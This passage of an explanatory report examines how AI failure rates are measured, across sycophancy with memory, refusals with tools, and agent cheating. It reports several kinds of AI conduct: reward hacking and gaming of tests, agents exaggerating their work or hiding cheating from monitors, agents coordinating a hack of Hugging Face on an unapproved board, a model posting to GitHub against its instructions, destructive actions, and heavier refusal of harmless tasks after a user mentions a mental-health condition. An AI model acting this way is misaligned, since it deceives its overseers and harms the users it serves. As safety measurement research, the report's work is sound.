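Another reviewer noted that SIM-VAIL defines each condition by its core features, while real people express the same condition in very different ways depending on their gender, ethnicity and education. Clinicians and chatbots may therefore recognize a simulated patient's condition more easily than a real patient's. If so, the tests would overstate how well models notice vulnerability.

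Other features could make models look worse. The simulated user in SIM-VAIL is an auditor instructed to probe the chatbot for failures, which few real users would do. It is hard to know which bias is larger.

Researchers have tried to make the simulations more lifelike. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats about mental health and gave Transluce anonymized patterns from them, which Transluce used to adjust its simulated users. *SimAI* (2026) gives each simulated patient a network of linked thoughts, emotions, behaviors and physical sensations. Each message the patient receives activates part of the network, which shapes the patient's reply. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the patients and rated them more authentic than patients simulated with other methods.

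None of these simulations lasts as long as the conversations in the worst known cases, where people exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over weeks or months.

Simulations are also much better at measuring what a chatbot writes than whether it harms anyone. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), language models played both the user and the assistant, and the simulated users responded only slightly to a sycophantic assistant. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that such an assistant is safe for people. Researchers still have to rely on clinical knowledge to decide that a reply would harm a person with OCD more than someone else.

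### What graders miss

The first version of the SIM-VAIL study reported a correlation of 0.9 between the risk scores of two model graders, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. But the two models could share the same mistakes, and the correlation between the study's grader and clinicians was only 0.49.

Much of the disagreement came from the clinicians, whose ratings of the same reply had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. The researchers treat this as the human ceiling for the task and conclude that their grader matches clinicians at least as well as clinicians match one another. But the ceiling is higher if each clinician's rating is a shared judgment plus independent error. A grader that matched the shared judgment exactly would then have a correlation of about 0.64 (√0.41) with a single clinician. The actual grader's correlation with a single clinician was 0.49, which implies a correlation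 of about 0.77 (0.49 ÷ 0.64) with the shared judgment, so it is useful but still makes errors.

Some of these errors could favor particular models. One reviewer saw signs that Claude rated its own replies as less concerning than GPT-5.2 rated them. That matters because a Claude model was the main grader and another Claude model had the best score. However, the high correlation between the two graders suggests that the overall pattern would hold with a different grader.

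The grader in *Lost in Delusion* read at most three earlier turns along with each reply, so it could have missed a failure that depended on something from the start of the conversation. It agreed well with human annotators on safety but much less well on empathy, where the annotators also disagreed among themselves.

Replies are hardest to grade when a good one looks like a bad one. Therapists who treat psychosis often validate a patient's feelings without agreeing with the belief behind them. "That sounds terrifying" is good care for someone who thinks the neighbors are spying, while "you're right to be afraid of them" reinforces the delusion. A SIM-VAIL reviewer added that playing down a symptom can sometimes help, because constantly watching for signs of a relapse can make people more anxious and raise their risk of having one. In *Lost in Delusion*, failures were associated with growing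 acceptance of the user's premises rather than with emotional validation, so a grader that penalized all validation would measure the wrong thing.

The same reviewer asked whether we should expect a chatbot to do better than an untrained friend, who would probably also reassure a person with OCD. The reviewer thought there was a good case for expecting this, and for having firm rules against immediate dangers and psychologically informed replies as the standard in other situations. A developer who disagreed would count far fewer failures in the same conversations.

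### Why simulations can't count vulnerable people

Researchers choose how many of their simulated users are vulnerable. Two fifths of the simulated users in SIM-VAIL have psychosis or mania, while OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of either. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which simulates how people behave after a mental-health crisis, gives some of its users a 50% chance of returning to the subject and committing to a next step. It warns that such probabilities are part of the design and don't estimate how often real people follow each path.

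A test's choice of cases also limits which vulnerable people it covers. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) observes that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies, which leaves a gap in knowledge about how models handle the full range of mental-health conversations. Such evaluations could miss someone who seeks reassurance 30 times a day but never has an emergency.

A developer that knows how common these conversations are in real traffic can calculate how much the failures add to the overall rate. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves delusions or mania, and that the rates from Transluce's difficult cases applied to all of them. A model that reinforced the delusions or mania 36% of the time would add 0.0036 percentage points to the overall rate, and one that did so 2% of the time would add 0.0002 percentage points. Both would round to zero in most published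 figures.

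## What do memory and custom instructions change?

Stored memory and custom instructions can raise or lower a model's failure rate, sometimes by a lot. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 moral questions on which the user had earlier expressed a mistaken view. GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it could read the earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only a memory system's notes on that conversation.

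### What the model reads besides the message

In a typical chat product, the context for a new conversation has four parts:

context = operator's system prompt + custom instructions + stored memories + the user's message

The operator is the business that runs the product. Custom instructions are standing text that the user writes, such as a job description or a request for blunt answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports, based partly on system prompts that people have extracted, that the main assistants appear to usually add stored memories to the system prompt as plain text at the start of each conversation. Other systems search the memories and add only those that seem relevant.

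Two people who ask "Should I quit my job?" may therefore be giving the same model very different contexts. One person's notes might mention a new job offer, while the other's describe a belief in a secret mission. An average over both can hide a configuration that fails often, as in this invented example:

| Configuration | Share of conversations | Failure rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
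| No memory or custom instructions | 80% | 1% | 38% |
| Memory only | 15% | 2% | 14% |
| Memory and an instruction to be supportive | 5% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 2.1% | 100% |

A developer who tested the model only without memory or custom instructions would measure a misbehavior rate of 1%, half the overall rate and a twentieth of the rate in the worst configuration.

### Two weeks of real use, with and without a memory profile

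*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of context from real users. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, such as one where a traveler went to a hotel and left a friend in an airport for 17 hours. In each dispute, forum members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

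The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile of up to 20 sentences drawn from that history. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
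| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the whole history it came from. But the prompt that introduced the profile also told the model to respond based on the user's personality traits. The increase therefore reflects both the information and the instruction to use it, and Jain and colleagues suggest the instruction may matter more. They could not test the memory features of commercial products, which may use different instructions.

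The changes are more informative than the starting rates. Reddit users had judged the full posts, but the models received versions of about 100 words with many details removed. In one shortened post, the user asks whether it is wrong to want some quiet after work when a friend often has guests over. Many people would say no, so some replies that counted as sycophantic may have been reasonable.

### Agreeing with users and mirroring their views

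Jain and colleagues distinguish agreement sycophancy, excessive approval of the user, from perspective sycophancy, excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. A model can describe a tax policy from a conservative angle for a conservative user without praising the user or agreeing with anything the user wrote.

To measure mirroring, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain policies on ten political topics, with and without each student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. Ratings were higher only when the model could infer the student's politics. They were a quarter to half a point higher when the student judged the model's guess about their politics very accurate than when the model made no guess.

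The average therefore didn't show how users differed. A student who had asked only about statistics software had given the model little to mirror, while one who had discussed politics might get noticeably different explanations.

### Newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, several of them from 2026. The rate rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile made little difference, so the increase didn't come simply from having a profile in the context.

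The effect of the profile fell to about 4 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated it from the message, so where a product places its memories could matter as well as what they contain. The profiles describe fictional people from an existing public dataset, and the researchers created each message to draw out agreement with a particular person. They therefore caution against treating the increase as an estimate for real products.

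In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that a profile can also make a model less deferential. They gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of a user, with no instructions on how to use them. The replies offered more emotional validation. When users asked for personal advice, the models were also more likely to question how the user had framed the problem, often by pointing to something in the user's personality. In debates, however, the profile made models more open to the user's position.

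On Reddit disputes like those Jain and colleagues used, the descriptions did not significantly change whether the models held the user responsible. This fits the idea that the instruction to use the profile caused much of the increase they found. But the studies used mostly different models, and a random description has less to do with the person asking, so those differences could also explain the result.

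### How notes can lose a correction

Bensal and colleagues used invented conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or a moral question. They asked a model the related question with no context, with the full conversation, or with the notes that a commercial memory system had made from it. They counted how often a model that was right with no context switched to the user's wrong answer.

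| GPT-5.2 | Full conversation | Notes from Mem0 | Notes from MemOS | Notes from Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 5.7% | 41.2% | 34.3% | 18.1% |
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% |

On the moral questions, Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens, so a long context can't be the cause. The main problem seems to be what the notes leave out. The full conversation includes both the user's mistake and the assistant's objection to it, but a memory system may store only the user's belief. When the researchers made the assistant more critical of the misconception, the rate with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while the rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

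These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because each memory store held notes from only one conversation, which was about the question the model was later asked. A real user's notes would cover many subjects.

Memory can also correct a model. Among questions that the user had gotten right and the model got wrong without context, the notes led the model to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral ones and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. A memory system that stores users' beliefs without checking them will pass on both accurate and mistaken ones. OpenAI's safety summaries are a narrower kind of memory, meant to lower the failure rate by recording signs of serious risk.

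### Fewer failures, but less useful memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases in which a stored belief might bias the answer to an objective question. The median failure rate was about 98%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the cases. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also generated three replies per case and counted the case as a failure if any reply was bad. If the replies were independent and every case equally difficult, GPT-5.2's 59% failure rate per case would mean that about 26% of its replies were bad (1 − 0.41^(1/3)).

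Turning memory off substantially reduced these failures, which shows that the memories contributed to them. But it also removes the benefits. The researchers tried a filter that passed on only memories with wording or meaning similar to the user's question, and measured the average effect at different levels of strictness:

| Kind of failure | No filtering | Strict filtering |
|---|---|---|
| A stored belief biases the answer | 88% | 14% |
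| An irrelevant memory affects the answer | 50% | 0% |
| The model doesn't make full use of a helpful memory | 20% | 97% |

The strict filter made the model safer mostly by reducing what it remembered about users. A developer who published only the first two rows could present this as a success, even though the model might forget a user's nut allergy and suggest a recipe containing nuts.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that rearranging the memories in the context, without deleting any or changing the model, reduced the use of irrelevant ones by 8% on average.

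### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Memory may have worsened sycophancy in a released product, according to OpenAI. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

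The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory worsen the effects of sycophancy "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

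Both observations could be true. If memory made replies much worse for 1% of users and slightly better for everyone else, the average would show no increase. OpenAI didn't publish separate rates with and without memory, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the company's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

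OpenAI first changed the system prompt, late on Sunday, April 27, to make the updated model less sycophantic. The next day it began restoring the older model, which took about 24 hours. For a short time, the same updated model therefore ran with a different system prompt. OpenAI didn't publish how well that worked, but a failure rate measured on Saturday might not have applied to the product on Monday morning.

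### Instructions about the user and about the model

Researchers can test the effect of standing instructions by adding them to otherwise identical requests. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) did this with 176 tasks for AI agents, each in a harmful and a harmless version. Some requests began with a short "About me" text about an office job and ordinary hobbies, like one a user might enter as custom instructions. Others had the same text plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

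The models generally completed somewhat less of the harmful tasks when they had the text about the user's job and hobbies, and often less still with the disclosure of a mental health condition, though many differences were too small to be statistically reliable. They also did worse on the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average score on these fell from 59.5% with no personal text to 50.7% with the job and hobbies and 44.6% with the disclosure. GPT-5.2's fell from 62.3% to 55.7% and 51.9%. A person who mentions a mental health condition could therefore get less help with ordinary work, which testing only harmful requests would not show.

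Other instructions tell the model who *it* should be. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), assigning the role of "Safety Monitor" raised the refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. But *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that at the start of conversations, models with an assigned persona answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests and moved closer to their usual behavior.

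*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that personal memories can make a harmful request seem justified, and that this depends heavily on what the memories are about.

### The same openers in ChatGPT and through the API

Most researchers test models through the API because they can automate it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the ChatGPT website. The researchers started conversations with 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies and feelings of special insight, and had another model, Kimi K2, play the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand. For the API conversations, the researchers used versions that OpenAI described as matching the models in ChatGPT.

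Two people graded each reply for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. The scores combine how often a behavior occurred with how strong it was, so they are not failure rates.

| Average score per reply | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
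| Protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, and its score for suggesting outside help was one fortieth as high. GPT-5 appeared slightly worse in ChatGPT, but each condition had only 14 conversations, so the difference in harmful behavior could easily be due to chance.

The gap also affects comparisons between models. GPT-4o's harmful score was 6.5 times GPT-5's through the API and 3.3 times in ChatGPT. Testing only through the API would have made the relative improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 look about twice as large as it did in ChatGPT.

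Kirgis and colleagues list possible reasons for the differences, including system prompts, safety filters, extra training and automatic switching to another model in sensitive conversations. They couldn't determine which of these mattered. They ruled out memory by using new accounts and temporary chats.

They also compared their API results from early October 2025 with a mid-August run of the same 14 openers. In August, GPT-5's harmful score was roughly ten times its protective score. By October, the protective score was higher, although the API version name had not changed. OpenAI updated GPT-5 that autumn, which may explain the reversal. A published rate therefore needs a test date as well as a model name.

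A failure rate from an API test with no system prompt or memory is a conditional rate, and few people use a consumer app under those conditions. It can overstate the product's failure rate, as it did for GPT-4o here and for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's suicide and self-harm conversations. It can also understate that rate if stored memories make the model more sycophantic. The error can go in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. They have to test the product in the configurations people use, and only its developer knows how common each one is.

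## Do models misbehave more in agentic tasks than in chat?

Models usually refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools than when they can only write a reply. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) found this in all 11 models it compared. Most other misbehavior is harder to compare, because agents can delete files, game tests or report unfinished work as done, and chatbots rarely have the chance.

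### Rates per action and per task

Because an agentic task may have hundreds of actions, agents can look safer or more dangerous than chatbots depending on the unit, as in this invented example:

| | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 100,000 conversations | 10,000 tasks |
| Steps | 500,000 replies | 2,000,000 actions |
| Bad steps | 500 | 1,000 |
| Jobs with at least one bad step | 250 | 500 |
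| Rate per step | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Rate per job | 0.25% | 5% |

The agent is half as likely as the chatbot to misbehave at each step, but 20 times as likely to misbehave at least once in a task as the chatbot is in a conversation. However, a task involves more work than a conversation. If one agentic task replaces 20 conversations, the user would encounter misbehavior about equally often either way (20 × 0.25% = 5%).

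Even if models misbehaved equally often in both settings, misbehavior in agentic tasks could do more harm. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, but an agent's action may be irreversible as soon as the agent takes it.

### The same request with and without tools

Researchers can avoid the difference in units by giving a model the same harmful request in both settings and counting refusals. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) is an early comparison of this kind. It used 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and gave agents simulated tools for searching the web, sending email and similar jobs. It also included similar requests that needed only a written answer. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agentic requests and 72.7% of the chat requests. Three Claude models refused more often than GPT-4o in both settings,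 and each had a refusal rate about 7 percentage points higher in chat than in agentic tasks.

Each 7-point Claude gap may be a difference of only three requests. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests that they come from 44 requests rather than the 76 the paper mentions. The agentic and chat requests were also worded differently, which could explain some of the gap.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe a 2025 result in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviors that the model had refused in chat. But people had rewritten the prompts for the agent, so the browsing tools may not have caused all of the difference.

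Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the wording of the AgentHarm requests the same and changed only the instructions and tools around them. They tested eight open-weight models. The table shows how often five of them refused:

| Model | Chat | Agent-style instructions, no tools | Tools available, but told to answer in words | Told to carry out the request with tools |
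|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Refusal rates fell in all eight models from the first column to the last, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Agent-style instructions alone made little difference. Refusals began to fall when tools became available, even though the researchers had asked for an answer in words. The models' internal activations still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the drop wasn't simply a failure to detect harm.

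The last column probably overstates the effect of ordinary agentic use, because the researchers explicitly told the models to execute the request. They also used a model to grade the chat replies, but looked for calls to the relevant tools when tools were available. A model that gave harmful help in words without calling a tool may have counted as refusing, which would make the measured drop in refusals too small.

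Takehi and colleagues found a smaller effect in newer models, several of them commercial. Each request combined text with an image, such as a photo of a pickpocket and a question about how to do it. The tools only helped the model examine the image, for example by zooming in or reading text, so they could not carry out the harmful act. The same grader judged the answers in both settings.

| Model | Harmful requests not refused, without tools | With tools |
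|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

Across all 11 models, the failure rate rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. What the tools returned seemed to matter little, since the failure rate was almost the same (34.2%, compared with 34.0%) when the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. They suspect that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool outputs fill the context. Repeating the request just before the final answer reduced failures in every model, which supports this explanation.

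They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls. This is weaker evidence that tool calls make refusals less likely, because a model that is about to refuse has no need to keep examining the image and so may make fewer calls.

### When fewer refusals don't mean more harm

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. A refusal in chat therefore doesn't guarantee safe behavior with tools. But these figures cover only requests that the model had refused in chat, where it couldn't do better with tools, so they don't show that the models behaved worse with tools overall.

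The picture changes when all the harmful requests count:

| Model | Not refused in chat | Unsafe tool call | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

Only Qwen and Llama made unsafe tool calls more often than they failed to refuse in chat. The first two columns measure different things, since a model can fail to refuse without giving harmful help. Command R's figure is low because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

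*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with scientific agents built on them. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of harmful requests on its own and 8.7% as part of an agent called DrugAgent. But few requests led to a harmful answer in either case (2.7% for the model alone and 1.3% for the agent), so counting only refusals would have made the agent look much less safe than the model.

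The same paper found that GPT-5.5 was less safe in agents than alone when an automated method kept rewriting requests to get past refusals. Alone, the model refused 80% of the time and gave harmful answers 2% of the time. In two chemistry agents, it refused 6% and 8% of the time and gave harmful answers 60% of the time. A fall in refusals can therefore leave the rate of harmful answers unchanged or raise it thirtyfold, so researchers have to measure that rate separately.

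A model can also refuse in words after it has acted. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models on requests for protected data, most of which used jailbreak techniques. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message in 21% of runs, compared with 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in 11% to 24%. The researchers conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgment about which calls to make. That may be too harsh, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and excluding those runs removes many of Claude's successes.

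Instructions also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with the neutral prompt, 73% with a reminder to check that each action was authorized, and 16% with encouragement to use tools freely.

### How often agents cheat

Some of the most common agentic failures are forms of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it properly. For example, an agent could make a program pass its tests without fixing the bug the tests were supposed to detect.

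Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes current cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

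| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

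The 0.8% cheating rate that Faisal reports for GPT-6.2 Astra is a percentage of runs, not of scenarios as written, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario. An average of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 (20% ÷ 25 = 0.8%). In the second case, a company whose work resembled that one scenario would care much more about the 20%. The average also weights every scenario equally, however often it arises in real work, so it isn't an overall rate for agentic use.

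These rates also aren't comparable with the tracker's figures for chat. GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4% on the chat test of safeguards against chemical weapons and 0.8% for cheating as an agent. But the 1.4% is the chance that a deliberate attack succeeds on one attempt, while the cheating occurred on ordinary tasks, so the two figures don't show that the model is less safe in chat.

### Why cheating rates differ between task sets

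METR reported in 2025 that the models it tested cheated far more often on some sets of tasks than on others. We would expect this, because an agent can cheat only when a task gives it a chance to, such as access to the code that scores its work. It may also be more likely to cheat when it can't succeed honestly.

OpenAI's o3 cheated far more often in one agentic setting than in another. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research asked models to beat a chess engine too strong for them. o3 never won a normal game, and it cheated in 88% of its runs. An earlier model, o1-preview, tried to cheat in 36% of 123 runs. The US standards agency NIST examined attempts at 40 cybersecurity tasks and found only one in which o3 had solved the task with a solution from the internet. With at least one attempt per task, that is at most 2.5% of attempts.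 But NIST counted only this kind of cheating, so the gap between the two settings may be smaller.

*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less at chess and tic-tac-toe when they had a workable honest option, which supports the idea that difficulty matters. A developer who tests an agent only on tasks it can easily complete may therefore find almost no cheating, and see much more when customers give it harder work.

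The denominator can exaggerate the effect of difficulty. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) gives a cheating rate of at least 16% for tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but this is a share of *successful* runs. Suppose that an agent cheats successfully in 4 of every 100 runs, whatever the length of the task:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
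| Honest successes | 76 | 21 |
| Successes by cheating | 4 | 4 |
| Share of successes that involved cheating | 5% | 16% |

In this example, the agent is no more likely to cheat on long tasks. Cheating makes up a larger share of its successes only because it succeeds honestly less often. The 16% helps someone decide whether to trust a successful result, but it doesn't measure how often agents try to cheat, because it excludes failed runs.

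### Impossible tasks and unreported obstacles

An agent that can't complete a task can report the problem, keep trying or pretend to have succeeded. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a setup error made a cybersecurity task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert, but it did no damage.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also covers tasks that models could solve. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, but more capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to do so. AISI takes this as a sign that the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on cheating. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, even when the model may have misunderstood them.

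AISI treats its rates as lower limits because its automated monitor may miss some cases. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a different study in which models explicitly justified the reward hacking in their reasoning in 72% of episodes. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed the other 28%.

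Search agents face a simpler kind of impossible task when the available documents don't contain the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), most agents made up answers to many of these questions. When the search tool explicitly declined to return results, three agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, declined to answer 83.7% of the questions on average, up from 24.4%. The rate for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, though an instruction in the prompt raised it to 17.3%.

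Agents can mislead people about their own work in the same way. METR found that on hard tasks, agents sometimes did an easier version of the task, justified the change to themselves and exaggerated what they had achieved.

The overall rate of such false reports can fall without any gain in honesty, because a more capable agent fails less often. If the old and new versions of an agent both hide a fifth of their failures, and the new version fails at 5% of tasks instead of 10%, the overall rate drops from 2% to 1%. Users might also check the new version's reports less carefully because it usually succeeds.

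### Failures that appeared only in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes serious gaps in the company's agentic tests. During limited internal use, a model that could work on its own for very long periods took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the model published them on GitHub instead, following the instructions for a public benchmark.

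OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behavior in use.

OpenAI describes two differences from shorter runs. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but the new one often kept trying, so it had more opportunities to do something wrong. Earlier models' low failure rates may therefore have come partly from giving up early. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Forgetting instructions could make each later action riskier, whereas persistence can raise the rate of misbehavior per task even if the risk of each action stays the same.

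After OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better, the model behaved as intended for longer. This suggests that forgetting was one cause of the failures, but OpenAI published no failure rates that would show how much it contributed.

A series of acceptable actions can also add up to something a user would never have approved, so OpenAI began to monitor whole runs as well as single actions. A per-action misbehavior rate would miss these failures because no single action would count as bad.

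### When agents copy each other

Developers increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent's failure can lead to more failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat succeed.

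In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall rate for a team can therefore depend heavily on how its agents are connected. If a quarter of the agents had a cheating neighbor, the overall rate would be 12.5% (25% × 44% + 75% × 2%).

The effect also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated on a different problem 70% of the time, even though they could no longer see any teammates' work on it, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. Tests of one agent at a time would miss this effect.

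Coordinated misbehavior has also happened outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The rate of misbehavior would look very low if a developer counted this as one incident, and much higher if the developer counted every agent that took part.

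Models can also differ in how often they take such actions on their own. In simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorized targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI had turned off the classifiers that would normally block such attacks, so the tests measure what the model attempts rather than what would happen in the released product.

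### How often agents misbehave in real use

Misbehavior rates are far lower in monitored use than in most tests. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found through monitoring that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). In replay tests set in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the older Opus 4.6.

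The gap is smaller than it looks because a task can contain many completions. At 0.01% per completion, up to 2% of tasks with 200 completions could contain a violation. The two figures also cover different behaviors, and the replay tests start from an existing history that may make a destructive action more likely. Dividing one figure by the other therefore wouldn't show how much worse the model behaves under pressure.

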